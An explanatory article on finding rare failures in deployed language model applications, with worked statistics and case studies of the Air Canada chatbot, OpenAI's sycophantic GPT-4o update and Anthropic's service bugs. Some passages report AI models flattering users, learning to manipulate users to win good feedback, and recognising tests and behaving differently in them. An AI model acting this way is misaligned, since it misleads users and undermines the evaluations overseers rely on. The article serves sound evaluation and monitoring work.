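# Detecting rare, specific failures in deployed language model applications

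## What is a rare, specific failure?

A language model application is a product built around a language model, a program that continues text. Common examples are customer-service assistants, tutors and tools that draft letters. Most of their failures are frequent and mild, such as vague or overly long answers. A rare, specific failure is a defined kind of bad output or action that occurs in a very small share of uses, perhaps one reply in many thousands. Examples include insulting a customer or giving out a stranger's home address. If a single occurrence matters to the people who run the application, the failure is a targeted risk, and they track it separately from average quality.

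### How an application produces a reply

When a user types a message to a support assistant, software assembles a much longer text for the model. This text starts with the developer's standing instructions (whom the assistant works for, what tone to take, what to refuse), followed by the conversation so far. The software may also search the company's help pages and add passages that match the question, which developers call retrieved documents. It may also give the model tools, which are functions such as an order lookup, and add their results to the text. A fault can enter at any of these points. For example, if the order lookup returns the wrong customer's record, the model will pass on the wrong customer's address even if the model itself works perfectly.

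The model then produces the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Developers usually exclude the least likely tokens from the draw. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), an account of faults in the company's Claude models, describes one method, top-p sampling, which limits the draw to the most likely tokens, enough to make up typically 99 or 99.9 percent of the probability. This removes most nonsense words, but unlikely replies can still occur because a reply takes many draws and their probabilities multiply. For example, a sequence of four phrases, each with a one in fifteen chance, comes up about once in 50,000 tries, even though each phrase would pass the filter.

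In practice, answers still differ when developers switch the randomness off by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely token. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a version of the downloadable model Qwen3-235B and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

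The cause was the load on the server. A server handles many users' requests in one batch, and the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a very slightly different sum, which is enough to change the choice when two tokens are nearly tied. Once the researchers had rewritten the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. The answer "New York City" was harmless, but a tester who asked the question ten times would have had only about an 8 percent chance of seeing it.

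A model's answers to the same question can vary widely in quality. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) had each model answer 60 clinical cases ten times, then calculated the expected worst score as more of the ten answers were included. Going from one answer to all ten lowered that score by about a third for MedGPT, a specialised medical model and the steadiest of the group, and by two thirds for Gemini-2.5 and Qwen3-235B. Newer models may well be steadier, but one good answer to a question is weak evidence that the next will also be good.

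### Evaluation, monitoring and prevalence

Evaluating an application means running it on test cases, or taking its live replies, and grading the results. An aggregate score averages many of these grades into one number, which can be high even when performance is uneven. In *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* (2026), an assistant averaged 23.15 points out of 24, although its scores on equivalent questions in three languages differed by up to 9 points. Monitoring means continuing to observe an application in real use, through logs, complaints and graded samples of traffic.

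Nobody can read a million replies, so a judge does much of the grading. A judge is a model or classifier that labels whether each output shows a failure. Judges make mistakes, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) lists its own judge as a possible source of error in its results. A judge that grades replies after they are sent is an evaluator, while a guardrail, as hamel.dev's *What's the difference between guardrails & evaluators?* uses the term, sits in the path of the request and can stop a reply before the user sees it.

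Prevalence is the share of replies, conversations or users in which a failure occurs, and a figure without its unit is close to useless. A routing bug that Anthropic introduced in August 2025 sent some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. At first it affected 0.8 percent of requests, and in the worst hour, after a further change, 16 percent. Yet about 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during the period had at least one message go astray. Someone who sends many messages has many chances to hit a fault. (The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to return to the same wrong server. That works in the other direction, by piling the bad replies onto people who already have some.)

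### A support assistant with two rare failures

In this hypothetical example, a shop's support assistant sends 1,000,000 replies a month. It insults a customer in 1 of 50,000 replies, or 20 a month, and shows one customer another customer's data in 1 of 500,000, or 2 a month. It also has a common fault. In 1 of 50 replies, or 20,000 a month, it leaves out something the customer needed, so the customer has to ask again.

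The monthly counts are simple products. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the rule as

E[failures] = Q × p

where Q is the number of queries and p the estimated chance of failure on each. The paper assumes independent queries under fixed conditions and offers the rule as a first approximation. Strictly, the average doesn't need independence; how the failures fall over time does. If the shop's leaks are independent of each other, about one month in seven will pass without any, though nothing has improved. If they all come from one faulty cache, the shop might have a quiet year and then 24 leaks in an afternoon.

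### Targeted risks and ordinary quality problems

The incomplete answers are 10,000 times more common than the leaks. An employee who reads 200 replies will find about four incomplete ones and almost certainly no leak. Medicine has similarly rare failures called "never events", which are grave errors such as surgery on the wrong part of the body. PSNet's *Never Events* (2019), a primer from a US government patient-safety site, cites an estimate that a typical hospital might see wrong-site surgery once in 5 to 10 years, and another of more than 4,000 surgical never events a year across the United States. A busy application is more like the country than the hospital, because it has enough traffic for very unlikely events to happen every month.

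The failures also differ in how much harm each occurrence does. An incomplete answer wastes a few minutes of a customer's time. A leak exposes someone who may not have been part of the conversation, and the shop cannot undo it. Factory inspectors have long sorted defects by severity. *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes*, a since-cancelled 1989 standard from the US Department of Defense, separated critical defects, which were likely to make a product unsafe for people, from major defects, which reduced its usefulness, and minor defects, which hardly did. Its sampling tables worked only for defect rates of 0.01 percent (100 per million) or higher. The shop's insults occur at 20 per million and its leaks at 2, so both are too rare for those tables.

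Good replies can make up for some failures but not others. An average fairly summarizes the service to a customer who gets nine full answers and one incomplete one, but the 499,999 replies without a leak don't help the person whose address went to a stranger. This is a reason to keep separate figures for different kinds of failure. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives an overall grade for people deciding whether to buy or release a system, and a separate grade for each type of hazard.

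Useful targeted risks are also easier to define precisely. Whether a reply contains data from someone else's record is a yes-or-no question, but completeness is a matter of degree, and two careful graders will often disagree about it. PSNet likewise lists being unambiguous among the marks of a never event. Insults are somewhere in between, since name-calling is plain enough but a sarcastic aside is not, and the count depends on what the shop counts as an insult. Until the shop has written that down, its "1 in 50,000" doesn't mean much. The paper on stress testing shows how one might handle this, with three nested definitions of failure: harmful replies only, then also replies that should have been refusals, then gibberish as well. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards institute's guidance on AI, cautions that failures without a good definition are hard to measure, and that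 this difficulty is not evidence that the risk is either high or low.

The shop also responds to the two kinds of failure differently. It rewrites help pages to reduce incomplete answers and is pleased if the rate falls from 2 percent to 1.5 percent. It investigates every leak because it wants to prevent the next one. American hospitals treat never events the same way. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, requires a root cause analysis after each one, and since 2009 the public insurer Medicare has refused to pay any costs of wrong-site surgery. This kind of prevention takes a lot of resources, and NIST warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because some incidents will happen anyway and the effort takes resources away from more useful work. The list of targeted risks therefore probably has to be short, like the never-event list for all of American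 medicine, which has 29 entries.

### Frequency times cost

NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. The simplest composite is expected loss, the number of occurrences multiplied by the cost of each. With some equally invented costs, the shop's month looks like this:

| Failure | Rate | Per month | Cost of each | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
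| Incomplete answer | 1 in 50 | 20,000 | $0.50 | $10,000 |
| Insult | 1 in 50,000 | 20 | $200 | $4,000 |
| Leak | 1 in 500,000 | 2 | $20,000 | $40,000 |

The leak is by far the rarest of these failures, but it costs four times as much in total as the incomplete answers, which are the most common. It would cost more than they do at any figure above $5,000 per leak. The insults would have to cost more than $500 each to exceed the total for incomplete answers. They cost only $200 each, so although they are also rarer than incomplete answers, their rarity alone is not a reason to give them special attention.

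That verdict on insults could change if a few of them cost far more than the rest. Suppose that 99 insults in 100 cost $200 each, and the hundredth, which the customer posts online and a newspaper picks up, costs $100,000. The average cost rises to about $1,200 and the expected loss to about $24,000 a month, well above the expected loss from incomplete answers. The shop would lose $4,000 in most months and more than $100,000 about every fifth month. A manager who had seen only three ordinary months of accounts would not know about the risk.

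Risk analysts therefore prefer to keep the parts visible. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) proposes a "set of triplets": what can happen, how likely it is, and what follows if it does. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) describes risk by the probability distribution of outcomes, which would show the shop its bad fifth month, while a single average hides it. Expected loss in the shop's dollars also leaves out the harm to the person whose data leaked, unless the law or the shop's conscience makes the shop count it.

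### The Air Canada chatbot

The line between the two classes can be blurred, as a case involving Air Canada shows. In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page where the airline said the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within the week, and spent months trying to get a partial refund.

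British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had made the statement negligently, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance had caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", held that the chatbot was part of the website, and ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

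The ruling carries limited weight. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a legal commentary, treats it as an incremental step from older law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the chatbot may not have been a language model. Rivers's reasoning would apply either way, since he saw no difference between a chatbot and a static page.

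The tests that separate leaks from incomplete answers give mixed results for this case. Nobody established how often the chatbot gave this answer, and if it gave it to everyone who asked, the failure was not rare. The loss was also small. But the chatbot's correct answers to other people were no defence, and the error is easy to define once found, because it contradicts a written policy. The airline also responded to the single fault by noting the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

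Of the five things Moffatt had to prove, only the misleading statement concerns the reply itself. He relied on it and lost money afterwards, when he bought the tickets. A judge that graded only the reply would have recorded a factual error, like a wrong baggage allowance, and it would have been no more than that for a customer who read the linked page first. Whether the error is an ordinary quality problem or a targeted risk therefore depends on its consequences, which the shop with the support assistant cannot see when the reply goes out. The shop can still identify the subjects on which customers are likely to lose money by acting on a wrong answer, and it can count any promise of a refund that its policy does not grant as a separate kind of failure.

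## Why do average scores and routine monitoring miss rare failures?

The shop's managers monitor the assistant using an average quality score, a few charts of how the service is running, and customer ratings. All of these can hold steady or even improve while the assistant insults 20 people and shows two customers somebody else's data. This happens for several reasons, each needing its own remedy.

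### Twenty insults in a million replies

Suppose a judge grades every reply from 1 to 5. The mean is 4.6, and an insult scores 1. The 20 insults then lower the mean by

20 × (4.6 − 1) / 1,000,000 = 0.000072

which takes it from 4.6 to 4.599928. A monthly report with two decimals shows 4.60 either way. To lower the mean by even 0.01, the assistant would have to insult about 2,800 customers a month, 140 times as many as it does.

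Chance moves the average score more than the insults do. If single grades typically lie about 0.8 from the mean (an invented figure), the mean of a million grades will drift by about 0.0008 from month to month even if the assistant doesn't change, which is 11 times the effect of the insults.

Improvements elsewhere can also outweigh the loss. Suppose the shop rewrites its help pages, and 5,000 replies that would have scored 3 now score 4.6. The mean rises by 0.008. If the same update doubled the number of insults, the mean would still rise by 0.0079, and a manager who judged updates by their average score would approve it.

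Averages can conceal common failures too. *Failure-Centered Runtime Evaluation for Deployed Trilingual Public-Space Agents* reports a pilot with a near-perfect overall average in which 14 of 27 groups of equivalent questions got different scores in different languages, and in 5 groups the gap was at least 3 points. The automatic judge's risk labels were not much help, since it labelled some low-scoring answers excellent. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a medical version of this problem, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named hidden stratification. A system that reads scans can have high overall accuracy and still consistently miss a rare, aggressive type of cancer.

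### Latency, error rates and satisfaction

Most companies that run software monitor its latency, which is how long a reply takes, and its error rate, which is the share of requests that end in a technical failure such as a crash or a timeout. Neither measure detects an insult, because the reply takes the usual time and has the usual length, and the server logs a completed request. They also miss a leak of someone else's order record, because the lookup succeeds and returns a valid record.

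*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is a NIST overview drawn from three workshops and 87 papers. It separates "operational" monitoring, which checks infrastructure, from "functionality" monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended. Workshop participants complained that it was often unclear what to monitor, and they mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data is easiest to get. These are practitioners' opinions and not measurements, but latency is a good example of the effect because ordinary server software already records it.

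A satisfaction chart is at least based on the replies themselves. Suppose customers rate 5 percent of replies and 90 percent of those ratings are good, so the shop has 45,000 good ratings out of 50,000. If all 20 insulted customers added a bad rating, the share of good ratings would fall by less than 0.04 of a percentage point. If they left ratings at the usual 5 percent rate, only one of the 20 would do so on average.

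For other failures, the rating may be misleading. A customer who is promised a refund that the shop's policy doesn't allow will probably be pleased with the reply. A person whose address was given to a stranger never sees the reply, so they can't rate it. Rao and colleagues also report a complaint from their workshops that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy.

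The best evidence comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which looked for conversations in which Anthropic's Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments on the user's behalf, or take over personal decisions. The study classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. So did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that did not fit their own values, and those conversations often contained expressions of regret. Users seem to mark down the harm they notice. This result is only suggestive, because each rating covers a whole conversation and the study cannot show how the same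 users would have rated a better answer.

Relying on ratings is more harmful when a developer also trains on them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found in simulated experiments that models trained to get good feedback learned to manipulate users for it, in ways that standard evaluations might not detect.

### Conversations that the tests leave out

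The shop also tests its assistant before each release with 500 questions that its staff wrote. The questions are polite, one message long and about common subjects, but real customers are sometimes furious, and a few argue with the assistant for half an hour.

The overall rate of a failure is a weighted sum over the kinds of conversation that an application handles:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each w is one kind's share of the traffic and each p is the failure rate within that kind. Suppose that 1 reply in 500 goes to an angry customer late in a long conversation, that 1 in 100 of these replies is an insult, and that the assistant never insults anyone else. That gives 2,000 such replies a month and 20 insults, or 1 in 50,000 overall. The staff's 500 questions include no such conversation, so their weight in the test is zero. The shop could run the test every night for a year and measure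 an insult rate of zero each time.

Rao and colleagues make the general point that controlled tests before release cannot account for the dynamics of real use. (Some models also recognise tests, and may behave differently in them.)

Grouping the replies makes the insults easier to detect. Among the 2,000 replies to angry customers, the insults lower the mean by 0.036, which is still small but 500 times their effect on the overall mean. The insult rate within that group, 1 in 100, is much more noticeable if somebody counts the insults.

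OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives real figures for a harmless quirk. The company's models had begun to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of replies but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins, so the word came up about 78 times as often per reply there as elsewhere. Failure rates can also vary widely by subject. In a sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe risk of distortion in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software development. Software made up about 40 percent of the traffic, so an average over all conversations, or a test set of mostly coding tasks, would understate the problem for people who ask about their relationships.

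However, a developer must know which groups to form before comparing them. *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out that this is often hard to know in advance, and that early methods for finding groups where a model performs poorly relied on labels that the data might not contain. The shop, for example, labels its conversations by language and product but not by anger.

### Failures that nobody had defined

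A judge can count only what someone has told it to look for. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. After releasing GPT-5 in August, the company analysed a sample and estimated that 0.07 percent of users, which would be about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

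The goblins show that a failure can be easy to count once someone has named it. No falling evaluation score had drawn attention to them. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked to include them in the check, and OpenAI found that use of the word had risen by 175 percent since the launch. Even then, OpenAI did not find the level alarming, and it traced the cause only months later, after a further rise.

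### Changes after the test

Test results apply only to the version the developer tested. A later change to any part of the application can introduce a failure, and the outside supplier of the shop's model makes some of these changes. Participants in the NIST workshops named rapid releases by suppliers as an obstacle to monitoring.

Changes also affect parts of the product they weren't meant for. OpenAI unintentionally rewarded creature metaphors in training, but only under the Nerdy personality. As mentions of creatures rose under that personality, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. Testing only the Nerdy setting would have missed the increase elsewhere.

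OpenAI has given one detailed account of how failures got past its checks, and Anthropic has given two. The failures were problems of quality or behaviour, and some were widespread. They show that even common failures can go unmeasured at companies that measure a great deal, though they are not examples of rare failures.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is about an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Sycophancy is the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their real interests. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

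OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday 28 April it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI did not say what share of replies was affected. The problem could have affected many people, since the company's first statement on it, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported 500 million weekly ChatGPT users.

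The update had done well in offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of prompts. It had also done well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares the results. These users seemed to like it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that they were more likely to come back each day. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it and its researchers were working on related problems.

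Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against the good results, released the update, and later called that the wrong decision. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post of the same name, the software developer Willison (2025) considers this the biggest miss. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

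OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users both to train the update and as one measure of success in the A/B test. A model trained to please its raters should score well on such a measure, so the good result was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI believes the new training reward based on these ratings also helped to weaken the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It had judged several of the update's changes beneficial individually, but suspects that they made the model more sycophantic when combined.

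OpenAI then added sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even if the evidence is qualitative or A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to publish known limitations with each update, and it planned a trial phase with volunteer users for some releases.

Restoring the old version only partly fixed the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version, from March, was itself one of the updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI had no established sycophancy test to run on the version it restored.

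### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs, August and September 2025

In the summer of 2025, the systems that ran Anthropic's models changed, but the models did not. The routing bug described earlier was one of three overlapping faults. It began on 5 August, when some requests started going to servers set up for very long inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The share of misrouted requests peaked during one hour on 31 August. The peak was much lower on Amazon's cloud service, at 0.18 percent, and on Google's the share stayed below 0.0004 percent. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and had extended it to all platforms by 18 September.

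A faulty configuration followed on 25 August. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai or Chinese word. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

At about the same time (the post-mortem gives both 25 and 26 August), engineers deployed new code for choosing tokens and removed an older workaround that had been masking a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The bug could exclude the most probable token from selection. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It also reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports that fitted the bug, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution. It did not publish what share of traffic was affected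 by either the stray characters or the compiler bug.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks, and releases them to small groups first. Its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that grades only the final answer will give full marks to a run that made a mistake midway and recovered. The compiler bug was also erratic, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the outcome could depend on whether the engineers had debugging tools switched on.

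Users had begun to complain in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not connect them with that day's load balancing change. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed contradictory.

Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. The company says these limits protect users but kept engineers from examining the replies they needed to find or reproduce the bugs. The shop's problem is worse, because an employee investigating a leak has to read a conversation that contains a stranger's data. A customer who reports a bad reply and agrees to let staff read it is therefore much more useful to the shop than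 another bad rating.

Anthropic said it would develop evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve real users. It added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and replaced the approximate calculation behind the compiler bug with an exact but slightly less efficient one. It also planned tools for investigating user reports while preserving privacy.

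### Anthropic's Claude Code changes, March and April 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another run of complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | In force (2026) | What went wrong | What earlier checks had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort of medium instead of high | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the tool less intelligent | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
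| Removal of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeated the removal on every later turn, and the model became forgetful | No fault in code reviews, automated tests or staff use |
| Instruction to keep final replies to 100 words in most cases, and text between tool calls to 25 | 16 to 20 April | Worse code | No decline over several weeks of testing |

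Anthropic did not publish the share of users each change affected. The lower effort setting reached most users, because most kept the default. The bug in the code that removed old reasoning affected only people who returned to an idle session. These two changes affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, while the length limits affected both of those models and Opus 4.7. Because each change affected different users at different times, the complaints together looked like a vague general decline.

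Anthropic lowered the effort setting because long waits could make the program appear frozen. The waits did get shorter, so the change would have looked like a success on a latency chart. The bug, however, probably did affect something users could measure, because Anthropic believes it explains why some of them reached their usage limits faster than expected.

The company's staff used Claude Code every day, but not all of them used the public version. Even when staff tested public versions, an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. After the bug was discovered, the company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Engineers found the harm from the length limits only when they removed instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these evaluations showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

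As in 2025, Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites a Fortune report that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's initial response. It also describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and found that the model had shifted from researching first to editing first. The post-mortem does not confirm all her claims, but InfoQ considers the symptoms a close match for the three causes. Laurenzo measured particular behaviours, such as how much the model investigated before it edited, whereas Anthropic's routine checks produced general scores.

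Anthropic said more of its staff would use the exact public version. Whenever it changed Claude Code's standing instructions, it would run a broad set of evaluations for each model and test the effect of each line. It would also add a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might make the model less capable.

### Would broader tests have caught these failures?

For some of the failures, the companies needed broader evaluation suites. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, so OpenAI lacked a test that a competitor already had. A broader set of evaluations found the 3 percent drop, and a check for Thai characters in English answers is easy to add. Broader suites help when nobody has defined a failure, provided that somebody then thinks of it, and when the existing tests leave out a kind of conversation that real users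 have.

Adding tests for a specific failure doesn't help much if their results are averaged with the rest. If a developer adds 100 sycophancy tests to a suite of 10,000 and reports one overall pass rate, a model that fails every new test loses only about one percentage point. The new tests need a separate score and a threshold at which they block the release. OpenAI had mostly used its existing hallucination and deception evaluations to track progress, so a sycophancy test used in the same way might not have stopped the April update.

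Even a very large test suite would also have missed some of the faults if it ran in the wrong place. The routing bug affected requests that went to the wrong servers, so tests on correctly configured servers would have passed. To find the Claude Code bug, a tester would have had to leave a session idle for an hour and then resume it in the public version. Both bugs show the need for tests on the live product, repeated after every change. More tests would not make user ratings a better guide to harm that users don't notice. OpenAI concedes that its evaluations won't catch everything.

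Rarity is another obstacle, and none of these companies faced it in the same form as the shop. Suppose the shop's staff work out that insults happen late in long, angry conversations, so they add one such conversation to their test and score it separately. Suppose also that the assistant insults the customer in 1 of 100 replies to conversations like this. If the staff generate only one reply, they have a 99% chance of missing the problem.

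## How many tests does it take to find a rare failure or rule it out?

If the assistant insults the customer in 1 of 100 replies to an angry conversation, a test of two replies misses the problem 98% of the time (0.99 × 0.99), and a test of 100 replies misses it 37% of the time. The shop's staff need 299 replies to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. That is practical, but they have to know which conversation to repeat. Otherwise, they have to test on ordinary traffic, where the rate is 1 in 50,000.

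### The chance of seeing at least one failure

The same multiplication works for any rate. If a failure occurs in a share p of replies, each test avoids it with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Suppose the staff enlarge their test from 500 written questions to 2,000 replies that they draw at random from real traffic, and that they read every reply without making a mistake.

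| Failure | Rate | Chance of seeing one in 2,000 tests | Tests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete answer | 1 in 50 | almost 100% | 149 |
| Insult | 1 in 50,000 | 3.9% | about 150,000 |
| Leak | 1 in 500,000 | 0.4% | about 1.5 million |

To be fairly sure of seeing a leak, they would have to read everything the assistant writes for six weeks.

Public safety benchmarks are also too small for failures this rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the chance of "false certification", where a model with a given harm rate gives no harmful answers during a test. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would miss a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 about 59% of the time. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviews, with 2,100 questions, would miss it 12% of the time. AdvBench is adequate for common failures, since it would miss a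 harm rate of 1 in 100 only 0.5% of the time.

Showing that a fix has worked takes more tests than finding the failure. Kaur estimates that a developer needs to run about 3,700 prompts on each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. By the same calculation, the shop would need nearly 1.9 million replies from each version of its assistant to detect that the insult rate had halved.

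### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the 2,000 replies contain no insult. The staff can now ask which insult rates would have made this result unlikely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper limit. For 2,000 clean replies the limit is 0.15%, or 1,500 insults in a million replies. The shop's assistant produces 20, so one that was 75 times worse could plausibly have passed the same test. (The limit does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower. That chance also depends on what the staff had reason to believe before the test.)

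*SignalCount* (2026) describes a system for estimating how many documents match a description. When a sample of n documents contains no match, the system uses this kind of limit at a 90% level, which gives about 2.3/n. The interface can then show "fewer than" the upper limit instead of a range of zero to zero, which would imply more certainty than the sample supports.

Once a failure turns up, the rule of three no longer applies. One insult in 2,000 replies suggests a rate of 500 per million, 25 times the true one, so the staff need a range around that figure. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the usual formula for large tests, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here it gives a range of −480 to 1,480 per million, but a rate can't be negative. If the test finds no failures, the formula gives a range of zero to zero.

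The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, avoids both problems. If the staff find one insult in 2,000, the lower limit is the rate at which they would have a 2.5% chance of finding one or more, and the upper limit is the rate at which they would have a 2.5% chance of finding one or fewer. The interval is then 13 to 2,780 per million. The staff should use this method whenever they have only a handful of failures. With several dozen, the two methods nearly agree. They should also say whether a limit is one-sided or two-sided, since the two-sided exact interval gives an upper limit of about 3.7/n for zero failures.

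A clean result can still shift the odds between two possible rates. Kaur compares a given harm rate with half that rate. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 clean answers multiply the odds in favour of the lower one by about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the factor is only 1.3. For the shop, 2,000 clean replies multiply the odds in favour of an insult rate of 10 per million over 20 per million by only 1.02. Even 100,000 clean replies, Kaur's example of a feasible maximum, would give a factor of 2.7 for insults and 1.1 for leaks.

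Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for the rarest harms and look for other kinds of evidence. That conclusion depends on the maximum number of tests one assumes. A company with a million real replies a month can test well over 100,000 of them if it can afford the grading, and some statistical methods estimate rare failure rates by extrapolating from fewer samples.

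### Tests that resemble each other

All of these figures assume that the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help to predict the result of another. Suppose the staff make their 2,000 tests by writing 80 questions in 25 wordings each. If the assistant handles one wording of a question well, it will probably handle the other 24 well too, so the staff learn less than they would from 2,000 independent tests.

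Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of tests in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and the 2,000 tests are worth about 590 independent ones. The upper limit after a clean result rises from 1,500 to about 5,100 per million. Kaur treats this as a rough approximation and prefers to model the groups directly, for example with a beta-binomial model, in which each question has its own failure rate. That gives about 3,000 per million here. If all wordings of a question always pass or fail together, the staff really have only 80 tests, and their upper limit is 3.7%, or 37,000 per million.

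Miller measured the effect on real benchmarks with Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large, so the result was only as precise as one from roughly 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which asks each of 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%. Because the increase varies so much between tests, developers need to measure the correlation between questions in their own. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library for calculating these standard errors.

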